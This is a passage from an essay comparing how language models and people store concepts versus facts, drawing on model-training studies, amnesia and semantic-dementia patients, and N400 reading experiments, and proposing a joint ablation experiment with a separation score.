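Researchers can also watch a model acquire concepts. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 concrete concepts, such as "dog", and 500 abstract ones, such as "love". They replaced the names with invented words and trained four models on general claims about the concepts, such as that an animal with an invented name can run. They tested the models on 500 of the concepts, using sentence patterns not used in training.

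They then trained the models on biographies, and the models forgot some of what they had learned about the invented concepts. The losses tended to be largest for the concepts the models had learned most strongly. In this case, learning facts about particular people damaged general knowledge about kinds of thing. Testing the opposite order, with biographies first and concepts second, would make the comparison more useful by showing how many facts about people survive.

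Similar concepts also interfered with each other. GPT-2 Large gave the correct completions an average probability of 0.58 when it learned a concept together with 100 closely related ones, and 0.76 when the other 100 were weakly related. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. "War" might therefore be harder to learn alongside "riot", "siege" and "rebellion" than alongside fruits. The damage from new training could depend on how similar the new material is, which would complicate any comparison between concepts and facts.

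Yao and colleagues also looked for the network of connections that a model needed for each concept. They kept only the most important connections, enough to preserve at least 70% of the model's performance. Concepts with denser networks tended to show larger gains in learning and larger losses later. The correlations were about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect, and random networks showed almost none. Each network covered several claims about one concept, so researchers could use the same method to compare the network for "war" with the one for the Crimean War.

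However, the experiment mostly tests general claims attached to a new word. A model that learns that "a dax can bark" and "a dax has four legs" might recognise the dax as a dog and use what it already knows, in which case it would have learned a new name rather than a new concept. Asking about properties missing from the training text would help reveal this. The researchers could also describe an unfamiliar animal and ask whether it is a dax, which would test more directly how the model sorts cases.

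The order in which a model acquires different kinds of knowledge could provide further evidence. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties, including parts of speech, types of named entity and broad categories of nouns, through the training of two Pythia models. At each of 19 points in training, they used probes to find the directions for each property, then measured how strongly changes along those directions would affect the model's errors in predicting the next token.

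Their measure, Concept Energy, compares this sensitivity with what random directions would give, on a scale where each extra point means a doubling. If the directions for a property have eight times their expected share of the sensitivity, they score 3. If the directions found by a probe trained on random labels have twice their expected share, they score 1. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a Concept Energy of 2.

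For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the probes' selectivity rose most steeply. For most of the properties that sort words into classes, Concept Energy peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Training therefore seems to act on a property's directions before probes improve fastest. But the properties are all features of language, and even the named-entity types are kinds such as "person" and "place". The study doesn't compare any of them with knowledge of a particular person or place.

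A researcher could save a model at many points in training and test how well each version sorts invented conflicts and recalls the dates of real wars. If the model could sort the conflicts after 2,000 steps but couldn't give the dates until step 50,000, its earlier sorting couldn't have depended on those dates, although it might have depended on other details of the same wars. The gap might also arise because the word "war" is much more common in the training text than any single date. To test this, the researcher could train a model on documents about fictional wars in which general claims and dates are equally common, and see whether the gap remains.

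## What brain injury and sentence comprehension show about people

Infections, strokes and dementia damage different parts of the brain, and psychologists can test what each patient still knows, although researchers can't delete a direction from a person's brain as they can from a language model. A patient who had forgotten the dates of every war but could still tell a war from a riot, together with a patient who had the opposite problem, would show a double dissociation. In healthy readers, electrodes on the scalp show how quickly the brain responds to a sentence that is false and to one that makes no sense.

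### Episodes, facts and word meanings

People can remember at least three kinds of thing about war:

| Kind of memory | Example |
|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Recalling the evening when one heard that the Falklands War had begun |
| General world knowledge | Knowing that Britain and Argentina fought the Falklands War |
| Word meaning | Knowing what "war" means |

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory in 1972. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) quotes his description of semantic memory as a "mental thesaurus" of words, their meanings and the relations among them. Researchers have since used the term for facts about the world too, so a study that only compares episodic with semantic memory can't show whether knowledge of concepts is separate from knowledge of facts.

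Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, draw the finer distinction between word meaning and general world knowledge. In their example, someone may be able to name a picture of a baseball and spell the word without knowing how many innings a game has. Word meaning is close to concept knowledge, but general world knowledge is broader than fact knowledge because it includes truths about baseball in general, such as the number of innings, as well as facts about particular games.

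### A woman who kept her words but lost her facts

Gregory and colleagues studied a woman they call LSJ. She had been a professional illustrator whose work appeared on covers of the *New Yorker*, and she played the viola, flew small planes and read widely about American history. In December 2007, when she was 57, a viral infection of the brain destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories. It also severely damaged the surrounding parts of her temporal lobes, especially on the left.

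LSJ can no longer form new memories, and she has lost most of her old ones. In 90 minutes of interviews she didn't recall a single specific event from her life. She was unsure whether she had ever been married, although she had been for about ten years.

Her knowledge of words survived much better. She scored 97 on the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, at the 42nd percentile, and slightly above average on another vocabulary test. She could read and spell normally, and her new drawings often included word puzzles. But she named only 2 of 60 famous faces and recognised only 2 of 26 famous landmarks, while healthy people of a similar age named about 53 of the faces and recognised about 18 of the landmarks.

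To find out how far the loss extended, Gregory and colleagues tested LSJ on six subjects, three everyday ones and three she had known well. For American history, they adapted 46 questions from the US citizenship test, such as "What are the two major political parties in the United States?" and "Who did the United States fight in World War II?" They gave LSJ each test twice, at least two months apart, and compared her with healthy people of about the same age and education. For the tests on painters and composers, the healthy volunteers also had training in art or music.

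| Task | Number of items | LSJ, first time | LSJ, second time | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the company from its logo | 61 | 6 | 5 | 45 |
| Name the occasion for a song | 20 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Answer questions about sports | 55 | 16 | 18 | 50 |
| Name the painter | 63 | 1 | 2 | 45 |
| Name the composer | 61 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Answer questions about US history | 46 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 42 |

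The ten healthy volunteers all scored between 40 and 43 on the history questions, so LSJ's scores were far outside their range. The result for composers is less striking because one of the trained musicians named only five.

LSJ might have known more than she could produce, so Gregory and colleagues also gave her answers to choose from. With three options, she chose correctly about 55% to 65% of the time for logos, songs and sports, where guessing would score 33% and the healthy volunteers scored above 90%. She did no better than chance on composers. In a second history test, she saw the names of 43 US presidents and 43 other famous men and had to pick out the presidents. She classified 59 of the 86 names correctly the first time and 65 the second, compared with 83 for the healthy volunteers. She did not identify Jimmy Carter or Bill Clinton as presidents. She also missed Barack Obama, but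 he was elected after her illness, so that error is only weak evidence about her old memories.

LSJ is a real person who partly resembles the woman in the thought experiment, who understands war but has never heard of an actual one. LSJ knows a normal range of words but has lost a great many facts. However, none of the tests required her to sort unfamiliar cases, so her general vocabulary is only indirect evidence that she understands words such as "war".

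The loss also doesn't exactly match the distinction between concepts and facts. Some of the sports questions were about rules, such as how many points a soccer goal is worth. Another was about which player throws the ball to the batter in baseball, and someone who can't answer that arguably doesn't know what "pitcher" means. LSJ's poor score on sports may therefore partly reflect a loss of concept knowledge.

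### Word knowledge on finer tests

Patients with amnesia usually do well on standard vocabulary tests. The most famous of them, known as HM, named about as many pictures as healthy people did. Duff and colleagues argue that such tests are too coarse. Many of the tests were designed to detect severe language disorders, so they ask patients to do things like name an apple or say whether "apple" is a word. A patient could pass them all and still know much less about apples than other people.

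Klooster and Duff tested how much patients with damage to the hippocampus knew about common words. The patients' familiarity ratings matched other people's, but they listed only about half as many features for words such as "shirt". They also listed fewer senses for words such as "lemon", which can mean a fruit, a colour or a faulty car. Patients with damage to a different part of the brain did better, so brain damage in general doesn't explain the results.

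In another study, Dawood and colleagues asked people to name 1,458 photographs, far more than the roughly 100 in earlier tests. Patients with amnesia named fewer photographs correctly and were more likely to use a general word, such as "bird" for a cardinal. A patient might likewise recognise a siege only as a war.

Listing a word's features tests more than knowledge of its meaning. Klooster and Duff's example features for "lemon" include coming from Asia, which most people would regard as a fact about lemons and not part of the word's meaning. Memories of particular events can also help. Stampacchia, Thompson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Shared processes resolve competition within and between episodic and semantic memory* that people may work out how "dog" and "beach" are related by recalling a day when they saw a dog on a beach. Patients without such memories might list fewer features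 even if their concepts were intact.

This explanation works less well for another of Klooster and Duff's tests, in which the patients only had to recognise synonyms. When asked to pick synonyms of "sudden" from words such as "beautiful", "quick", "surprising" and "thirsty", they were less likely than other people to choose the right ones. So the patients' concepts do seem thinner, although the damage is much milder than LSJ's loss of facts.

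Learning a new concept can also depend on the hippocampus. Gabrieli and colleagues tried to teach HM eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit", and he hadn't learned any of them after 20 attempts. Healthy people needed about seven attempts. But Vargha-Khadem and colleagues studied three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged in childhood, and they had learned language and facts well enough to attend ordinary schools, despite very poor memory for events. Duff and colleagues note that such people still learn more slowly in laboratory tests. Long exposure may partly make up for the damage, and it seems to do so for both words and facts.

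### Semantic dementia

Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of what things are. It begins in the anterior (front) temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. *Frontotemporal dementias* (Leyton and Hodges, 2010) describes patients who speak fluently and grammatically but use fewer and fewer words. They may be able to repeat "hippopotamus" but have no idea what it means. They also do badly at matching pictures that belong together, so they have lost more than words. Their memory for recent events is largely intact at first.

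Patients lose specific distinctions before general ones. In Leyton and Hodges's example, a patient can still name a horse but calls a zebra a horse too, and may later call it just an animal. Hoffman (2018), in *Divergent effects of healthy ageing on semantic knowledge and control*, describes three properties that make a piece of knowledge last longer:

- The person has encountered it often.
- It is typical of its category.
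- It is true of many different things.

Zebras have all the features that make something look like a horse, and people also see those features in horses, donkeys and ponies. Only the stripes set zebras apart, and most people see few striped animals. If a disease weakens everything a patient knows about zebras, the shared features will last longest, leaving the patient with the idea of a horse.

The same process could make a person lose facts about particular wars before the concept of war. Suppose someone has read about each of 50 wars ten times, and each reading strengthens what she learns by 1. The claim that wars have at least two sides then has a strength of 500, while the date of the Crimean War has a strength of only 10. If a disease subtracts 50 from everything, the date disappears but the general claim only falls to 450. The result looks as if concepts and facts were stored separately,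 although this toy model has only one store and one kind of damage.

### Why people and landmarks go too

Knowledge of particular people declines along with knowledge of kinds of things. In *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage*, Rouse, Ramanan and colleagues (2024) tested 16 patients with semantic dementia, 17 people with one anterior temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy, and 14 healthy people. The table shows average scores on three tests of general knowledge.

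| Test | Healthy | Left lobe removed | Right lobe removed | Semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a picture (out of 32) | 31.9 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 15.7 |
| Choose a synonym (out of 48) | 47.9 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 36.6 |
| Match a word to a picture (out of 36) | 35.9 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 32.0 |

Rouse and colleagues then showed everyone photographs of famous people and asked them to choose the right name from four. Of the patients with semantic dementia, 94% scored below the normal range, and many did little better than guessing. To check whether these patients had a special problem with people or faces, the researchers added an equally difficult test with landmarks such as the Taj Mahal. Every patient with semantic dementia failed the landmark test.

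Rouse and colleagues conclude that the anterior temporal lobes support a single system for all concepts, including those of particular people and places. On this theory, the system is a hub that combines what a person has seen, heard and read about a thing. Recognising the Eiffel Tower requires telling it apart from every other tower, while recognising something as a building requires only rough distinctions. Damage to the hub therefore impairs the most specific knowledge first.

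The epilepsy patients fit this account. They named ordinary pictures almost as well as healthy people, but 80% of those without the left lobe and 86% of those without the right one failed the landmark test. The second group had only seven members, so its percentages are rough. About 70% of all the epilepsy patients also scored slightly below normal on general knowledge. Mild damage to the hub seems to affect knowledge of individuals most and general knowledge less.

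Removing one lobe did much less harm than semantic dementia, even in patients who had lost about as much tissue in total. Rouse and colleagues suggest that the two lobes hold partly overlapping information, so one can compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating language models presents a similar problem, because they can also store the same information in more than one place.

### A one-way dissociation

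These patients show a dissociation between concepts and facts in only one direction. LSJ lost facts and kept most of her vocabulary. A double dissociation would also require patients who lost their vocabulary but kept facts of the kind LSJ lost. Patients with semantic dementia lose their vocabulary, but nearly all of those tested by Rouse and colleagues also failed to match famous people and landmarks to their names.

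There is better evidence for a double dissociation between episodic and semantic memory. Stampacchia and colleagues contrast semantic dementia, which destroys conceptual knowledge but largely spares memory for recent events, with amnesia, which mainly affects memory for events. This contrast differs from the one between concepts and facts, though the two are easy to confuse because remembering events and knowing facts can both involve particulars. The date of the Crimean War, for example, is a fact that belongs to semantic memory for everyone alive today, because nobody remembers the war itself.

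The evidence lacks a patient who knows that the Crimean War ended in 1856 but can't tell a new war from a riot. The kind of thing the patient no longer understands would need to be more familiar than the instance they remember. A patient with semantic dementia who still recognised her own house but not a zebra would not count, because she has seen her house far more often.

### Are facts simply harder?

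Facts may just be harder than concepts, or less practised, and either could explain a one-way dissociation in patients as well as in models. A researcher can address difficulty by choosing tests on which healthy people do equally well. If a patient fails one test and passes the other, the difference can't just reflect how hard the tests are for everyone.

Gregory and colleagues didn't set out to match LSJ's vocabulary and fact tests in this way, but their results allow a rough comparison:

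| Test | Healthy people | LSJ |
|---|---|---|
| Name pictures of objects | 93% | 82% |
| Name famous faces | 88% | 3% |
| Answer questions about US history | 91% | 40% and 42% |
| Answer questions about sports | 91% | 29% and 33% |
| Name the occasion for a song | 90% | 20% and 35% |

All five tests are about equally hard for healthy people, but LSJ did far better on the first. The first two have the same format, since in both she had to name what a picture showed. She matched unfamiliar faces normally, so she could see the famous ones clearly enough. Lack of practice isn't a convincing explanation either, because Americans hear songs such as "We Wish You a Merry Christmas" every year.

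The comparison is limited, partly because the healthy people who took the object and face tests were not the ones who answered the history questions. LSJ's score of 82% for naming objects was also at the very bottom of the normal range, so her knowledge of words may not be completely intact. Gregory and colleagues add that her losses may be unusually broad even for someone with such severe damage. Still, a difference in difficulty between the tests does not easily explain the large gap between her object and face scores.

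The objection is stronger for semantic dementia. Hoffman gave young and older adults a 96-item synonym test that patients with semantic dementia had also taken. The patients often got wrong the same items that the young adults found hard, especially rare and abstract words. Both groups seem to have had trouble where their knowledge was weakest, the patients because of the disease and the young adults because they had not yet had time to learn more. The words lost first in semantic dementia are therefore largely the harder ones.

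Hoffman's older adults, by contrast, knew more words but did worse when the right answer was only weakly related to the question and a wrong answer was strongly related. Patients with semantic aphasia found the same items hard. They have trouble controlling how they use their knowledge, usually after a stroke. Two tests can therefore have the same average score but be difficult for different reasons. A question about the date of the Crimean War might be hard because the date is unfamiliar, while one about a border skirmish might be hard because the skirmish resembles both a war and a riot.

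In Stampacchia and colleagues' experiments, ten such patients matched words to pictures almost perfectly but often failed to find the less common meaning of an ambiguous word. They connected "bank" and similar words to that meaning 54% of the time without help, 74% after a sentence that hinted at it, and 45% after a sentence that suggested the wrong one. They hadn't lost the meanings, since a hint was often enough to retrieve them. A fair comparison of concepts and facts should therefore use tests with similar competition between answers, as well as similar average difficulty.

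Matching also fails if the tests are too easy. Nearly everyone in Rouse and colleagues' healthy group got full marks on a test of matching words to pictures. Someone could lose a good deal of knowledge about ordinary objects before scoring lower on such a test. Tests on which healthy people score about 80% would reveal smaller losses.

### White trains and sour trains

Reading experiments can test whether people use the meanings of words before they use facts about the world. If they do, they should notice a meaningless sentence sooner than a false one.

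The best-known test is a 2004 experiment by Peter Hagoort and his team. Dutch volunteers read sentences such as these while electrodes recorded their brain activity:

- **True:** Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded.
- **False:** Dutch trains are white and very crowded.
- **Meaningless:** Dutch trains are sour and very crowded.

Dutch people know that their trains are yellow, so a sentence that calls them "white" is false but makes sense. "Sour" describes tastes and doesn't apply to trains. The researchers measured the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to fit into the sentence.

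Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* reports that "sour" produced the largest, but readers seemed to detect the two problems equally quickly. Brain scans also showed more activity in the left inferior frontal cortex for both words. But the rhythms of electrical activity differed, so the brain did not treat a false sentence and a meaningless one in exactly the same way. The paper cites replications by Metzner and colleagues and by Dudschig and colleagues.

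The timing is evidence against a two-step process in which readers finish working out what a sentence means before they check it against the world. Hagoort, Baggio and Willems later claimed more generally, in *Semantic Unification*, that world knowledge, information about the speaker and earlier parts of a conversation all affect interpretation immediately. *When Elephants Fly* (2009) gives an example from another experiment, in which a fact about one electrician overrides a generalisation about electricians. Readers slow down at "herself" in "The electrician taught herself", because most electricians are men, but not if they have already read that this electrician is a woman.

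None of this rules out a separate dictionary, because the experiment measures when the reader combines word meanings with facts, not where the brain stores them. A reader could look up the two in separate stores at the same time, and the N400 would still begin at the same moment for both.

The shared location is also weak evidence for a shared store. *MUC (Memory, Unification, Control) and beyond* reports that the left inferior frontal cortex is also more active when people hear ambiguous but sensible sentences, such as "There were dates and pears in the fruit bowl." The stroke patients studied by Stampacchia and colleagues all had damage to this region, and their main difficulty was selecting the right information. The region may therefore help people choose between meanings, whichever store the information comes from.

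*Copredication in Context* interprets the result without assuming a mental dictionary separate from knowledge of the world. On its account, a Dutch reader's knowledge of trains includes yellow as a highly probable colour. Another colour is a small surprise, because trains elsewhere have other colours. "Sour" is a bigger surprise, because that knowledge has no place for a taste. The difference between a false sentence and a meaningless one would then be a matter of degree, as Quine's argument about meaning and fact suggests.

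### A gap of 200 milliseconds

Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, challenged the claim that readers detect false and meaningless sentences equally quickly. They suspected that some of the sentences tested earlier had led readers to expect a particular word. After "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited", for example, readers expect "Germany", so any other word may surprise them, whether it makes the sentence false or meaningless.

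They tested this by giving 18 English speakers sentences that many different words could complete:

| Sentence | True | False | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the age of eight, children start to … and to write. | read | smoke | bark |
| The Beatles were … in the 60's. | popstars | lawyers | horses |
| Mines are … and dangerous. | dark | crowded | happy |

In a separate test, people asked to complete the sentences chose the true word only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% in Hagoort's experiment. Martin and colleagues also asked each reader afterwards which sentences were true, so that they could exclude any false sentence the reader didn't know was false.

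Meaningless words again produced the largest N400, followed by false ones. But responses to meaningless words began to differ from responses to true words after about 150 milliseconds, and responses to false words after about 350. Martin and colleagues conclude that readers use the literal meanings of words about 200 milliseconds before they use facts about the world.

This gap is the best evidence here that readers consult something like a dictionary first, but it could have other explanations. Meaningless sentences had a larger effect overall, and a large effect can become statistically detectable earlier than a small one even if both begin together. Sentences whose truth a reader didn't know also produced an early response like the one to meaningless sentences, although many of them made sense. That result is tentative because only about 10% of the sentences fell into this group, but it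 suggests that the early response isn't specific to violations of word meaning.

Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that the false words may simply have been more closely related to the rest of the sentence than the meaningless ones. In an experiment by Fischler and colleagues, described in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, the N400 was larger for the word less closely related to "bee", whether the sentence was true or false. "A bee is a truck" (false) produced a larger N400 than "A bee is an insect" (true), and "A bee is not a truck" (true) produced a larger N400 than "A bee is not an insect" (false).

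Even a real gap would not necessarily separate concepts from facts about instances. "Dutch trains are yellow" and "Mines are dark" are claims about kinds of thing, while "The Beatles were popstars" is about one particular group, so both experiments compare word meanings with everything else people know. "Wars are silent" and "The Crimean War ended in 1956" would both count as false in such an experiment, although only the second requires knowing about a particular war.

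## One test for both models and people

No published experiment appears to use the same questions to separate concept knowledge from fact knowledge in both models and people. The experiment described here is a proposal that combines existing methods. But researchers have asked models and people the same questions about other concepts, and their results affect how the war experiment should work.

### The questions

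The experiment needs six sets of questions, three about war and three about elections. Elections are a useful comparison because they also have sides, winners, dates and famous examples, but no fighting.

| Task | War | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an invented case | All winter, trained fighters from two valleys killed each other over a bridge. This was a war. | The people of Quell each put a stone in one of two jars to choose a mayor. This was an election. |
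| Judge a generic claim | Wars cause refugees. | Elections attract advertising. |
| Recall a fact | The Crimean War ended in 1856. | Abraham Lincoln first won the presidency in 1860. |

Every question asks whether a statement is true or false, so the tasks have the same format, and half of the statements in each set should be false. The researcher should write more questions than she needs, then choose among them so that healthy people and the unmodified model both average about 80% correct in every set.

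This matching probably rules out the strongest models, which know far more dates than most people. They may also be the wrong models to compare with people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models the same questions about everyday causes and effects. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. The model whose answers best matched people's was Gemma 4 12B, which scored 61%. Its weights are also public, as the interventions require.

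### What happens when models and people answer the same questions

The closest precedent for the classification task is *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which used 138 invented insurance claims that more than 1,300 people had judged in an earlier study. In one claim, a policy covers a car's "accessories", and the reader has to decide whether a satellite navigation system is one. The researchers gave the claims to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and phrased each question in nine ways.

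With the best phrasing, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people considered a claim covered. They could predict the majority's view of 83% of the claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". GPT-4's answers still differed sharply from people's on some claims. For example, only 17% of people thought that a policy for escaping water covered damage from a cracked bathtub full of paint, but GPT-4 gave "covered" a high probability.

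Rewording the question changed the verdict of every model. Of the 2,070 model-claim pairs, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings. Some phrasings would confuse anyone, such as asking whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered. People saw only one phrasing, so nobody knows how often rewording would have changed their verdicts. In the war experiment, both people and models should answer several phrasings of each question.

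For generic claims, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, gave 12 models 84 statements that people had already rated, such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". People's ratings depended on prevalence (*P*), which is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. They also depended on cue validity (*C*), which is how strongly the property points to that kind and not a similar one, from −3 to 3. For statements that give a kind a property, this formula predicts how acceptable people find them, from −3 to 3:

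acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

Suppose people think that a fifth of wars end in an armistice and a fifth last less than a month, so *P* is 20 for both. An armistice points strongly to a war (*C* = 2), while a short duration points away from one (*C* = −2). The formula gives 0.91 for "Wars end in an armistice" and −2.93 for "Wars last less than a month". People would accept the first claim and firmly reject the second, even though they think both are true of the same share of wars.

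The models combined prevalence and cue validity in much the same way, though less clearly. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged a statement factually accurate, so the researcher should score generic claims separately from the other two tasks.

How closely models resemble people also depends on the task. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into types, such as emotions and word associations. No model's mix of answer types correlated above 0.37 with people's, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. When the same models instead rated nouns on scales such as emotion and morality, the best correlation was 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Either task alone would have been misleading about how similar models and people are.

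Models and people can also give similar ratings on average but differ in how much their ratings vary. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 people and eight models rated 270 emotional situations on scales such as pleasantness. The models arranged the emotions roughly as people did, but drew sharper boundaries between them and rated different situations involving the same emotion more alike. A model might likewise agree with most people about which conflicts are wars but treat a border skirmish as a clearer case than people do. The researcher should therefore compare the model's probability of "war" with the share of people who call each case a war. Classic psychology experiments measured people's certainty about hundreds of category members, and *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses their data to assess models. Those examples are items such as fruit and clothing, so the war experiment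 would need new ratings.

### The model version

The researcher tests the model in four steps:

1. Measure its accuracy on all six sets of questions.
2. Weaken the "war" direction and retest all six sets.
3. Restore the model, weaken its knowledge of the wars named in the fact questions, and retest.
4. Restore it again, weaken something unrelated as a control, and retest.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) makes a similar prediction about two other abilities, recall of facts and reasoning. Disrupting either one in a model should leave the other intact.

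A random direction is the simplest control, but it may disturb the model too little. When Abassy and colleagues pushed activations in six models along a direction for factual accuracy, acceptability ratings rose by 0.59 to 2.50 points per unit, while random directions changed them by at most 0.11. A better control for "war" would be the direction for an unrelated concept, such as "bridge", weakened enough to change the model's next-word probabilities as much as weakening "war" does. The matching control for step 3 would weaken knowledge of famous bridges.

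The election questions show whether the damage is specific to war. If the model can no longer recognise an invented election either, the intervention has probably damaged its ability to classify events in general. The researcher can then repeat the experiment, weakening "election" and using the war questions as the comparison.

Each intervention should run at several strengths. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) deleted increasing portions of a model's memory component and tested whether the model could recall single facts and combine two facts in new ways.

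| Memory deleted | Recalls a fact | Combines two facts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | 52% |
| 50% | 79% | 2% |
| 75% | 12% | 0.1% |

Before any deletion, the model combined facts correctly 81% of the time. Larger deletions destroy its ability both to recall facts and to combine them, but a researcher who tried only the smallest deletion might conclude that the memory component matters only for combining them.

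The retests also need new questions, because the effects of damage can be specific to one task. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, ablations that produced a pattern of errors in a task about Cinderella rarely produced the same pattern in a task about a sandwich.

### Three versions for people

In the simplest version, healthy adults answer all six sets, and the researcher correlates their knowledge of war facts with their accuracy on invented conflicts. People who are good at tests may do well on both, so she has to allow for general ability, perhaps using the election scores to measure it. Suppose the two war scores have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with general ability. The correlation that remains is

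(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 0.06

so general ability would explain nearly all of the relationship. Even a correlation of zero would be weak evidence that the concept is separate from the facts. Nearly every adult knows about the World Wars, and memories of a few wars may be enough to classify others.

Comparing patients with amnesia to healthy people comes closer to an intervention. However, many of these patients still know what they learned before their amnesia began. Duff and colleagues report that this seemed to be true of HM, and *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* describes five more such patients. The researcher would need patients with broader damage, like LSJ, or questions about wars that started after the patients developed amnesia. Questions about these later wars would show whether people can classify conflicts without ever having learned facts about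 them, but not what happens when people lose facts they once knew.

*Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* gives two standards for judging a single patient. A classical dissociation requires one score below the normal range, another within it, and a significant difference between the two. In a strong dissociation, both scores are below normal but differ significantly. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* looked for strong dissociations between patients' grasp of social concepts and their knowledge of the consequences of social behaviour. This contrast resembles the one between classifying wars and judging generic claims about their effects. Because the study tested 19 patients, it required p < 0.0026 for each, so that chance would rarely produce a dissociation.

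Patients with transient global amnesia, a temporary memory disorder, could serve as their own comparison. In *Hippocampal contributions to semantic memory retrieval*, Sandikci, Ebert and colleagues (2025) collected data from 17 patients during and after an episode. Researchers could ask the war questions at the same times, although these patients may also remember facts they learned before the episode.

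The remaining version adds knowledge instead of removing it. One group reads about a fictional war in which hired crews cut each other's fishing nets and nobody died. The other reads an equally long account of a fictional election. If the first group then uses "war" for more of the bloodless disputes than the second group does, learning about one instance has changed how they apply the concept.

The most revealing questions are those where a rule and resemblance to a known example give different answers. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, volunteers learned to sort nonsense words into animals, which ended in "k", and plants, which ended in "t". They then saw "lonsint", which is a plant under the rule but looks like "lonsink", an animal they had already seen. For war, one question could describe a bloodless dispute that closely resembles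 the fictional war, and another could describe a violent conflict that has little in common with it.

The researcher can also wait for people to forget. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, healthy volunteers learned new facts in two sessions. Twelve weeks after the first session, they recalled 20% of the facts from that session and 41% of the facts from the second. If people had forgotten most facts about the fishing-net war after three months but still classified disputes differently, the change wouldn't depend on facts they could recall. Jon, a patient with amnesia, learned more slowly than the volunteers but recalled 17% and 33%, so patients like him could take part too.

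Models can take this version of the test with the story in their prompt. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) used eight example problems, some about products for pleasure and some about products for practical use. Changing the mix shifted models' choices about a different product. Context affected ambiguous decisions most, so borderline conflicts should be the most sensitive test.

### A separation score

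A single number can summarise each intervention's effect on the war questions:

separation score = (concept loss − fact loss) − (concept loss under control − fact loss under control)

Each loss is the fall in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points. The concept items are the invented conflicts, and the fact items are the questions about real wars. A positive score means the intervention lowered accuracy more on the concept items than on the fact items, and a negative score means the reverse. For a patient, the loss would be how far the patient's accuracy falls below the average for healthy people, and patients with damage to other parts of the brain would replace the control intervention.

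All the figures in the next table are invented. For simplicity, both interventions share one control.

| Result | Intervention | Concept items | Fact items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 80% | 80% | |
| Both | Control | 77% | 76% | |
| Separation | Weaken "war" | 56% | 75% | 20 |
| Separation | Weaken named wars | 76% | 54% | −21 |
| No separation | Weaken "war" | 62% | 58% | −3 |
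| No separation | Weaken named wars | 68% | 63% | −4 |

In the first result, weakening "war" lowers performance by 24 points on the concept items and 5 on the fact items, while the control lowers it by 3 and 4. The score is (24 − 5) − (3 − 4) = 20. Weakening the named wars gives a score of about the same size with the opposite sign, so the two interventions form a double dissociation.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that a single source can't produce this pattern if neither measure falls as the source gets stronger. Here, a single store would have to be both weaker and stronger after weakening "war" than after weakening the named wars, which is impossible.

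A single store could easily explain the second result, that weakening "war" lowers both scores more than weakening the named wars does. Weakening "war" may do more damage to that same store.

Small scores may also be noise. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error of a score is roughly 6 points, assuming the four accuracies that determine it vary independently. A score of 20 is more than three times that, while −3 and −4 are too small to distinguish from zero.

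*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* discusses a long-standing criticism of this kind of inference by some psychologists, that double dissociations are informative only if the mind consists of separate modules. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, that the two abilities don't depend on one store alone.

### What each theory predicts

The five theories of concepts make different predictions about how people and models will classify cases after forgetting real wars, losing general knowledge of war, or learning about the fishing-net war.

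| Theory | Forget real wars | Lose general knowledge of war | Learn about the fishing-net war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | No change | Errors wherever a lost condition matters, but "Wars cause refugees" may survive | No change, unless the learner revises the definition |
| Prototype | No change | Errors on unusual wars first, and weaker generic claims | A tiny change for all cases |
| Exemplar | Errors if the wars' features are lost, but not if only names and dates are | No separate general knowledge to lose | A large change for similar cases |
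| Theory | No change | Errors about motives and causes, and about generic claims that follow from them | A change only if the story alters the learner's view of why wars happen |
| Atomist | Depends on which beliefs help with sorting | Worse sorting, though the concept itself may survive | Depends on which beliefs the story changes |

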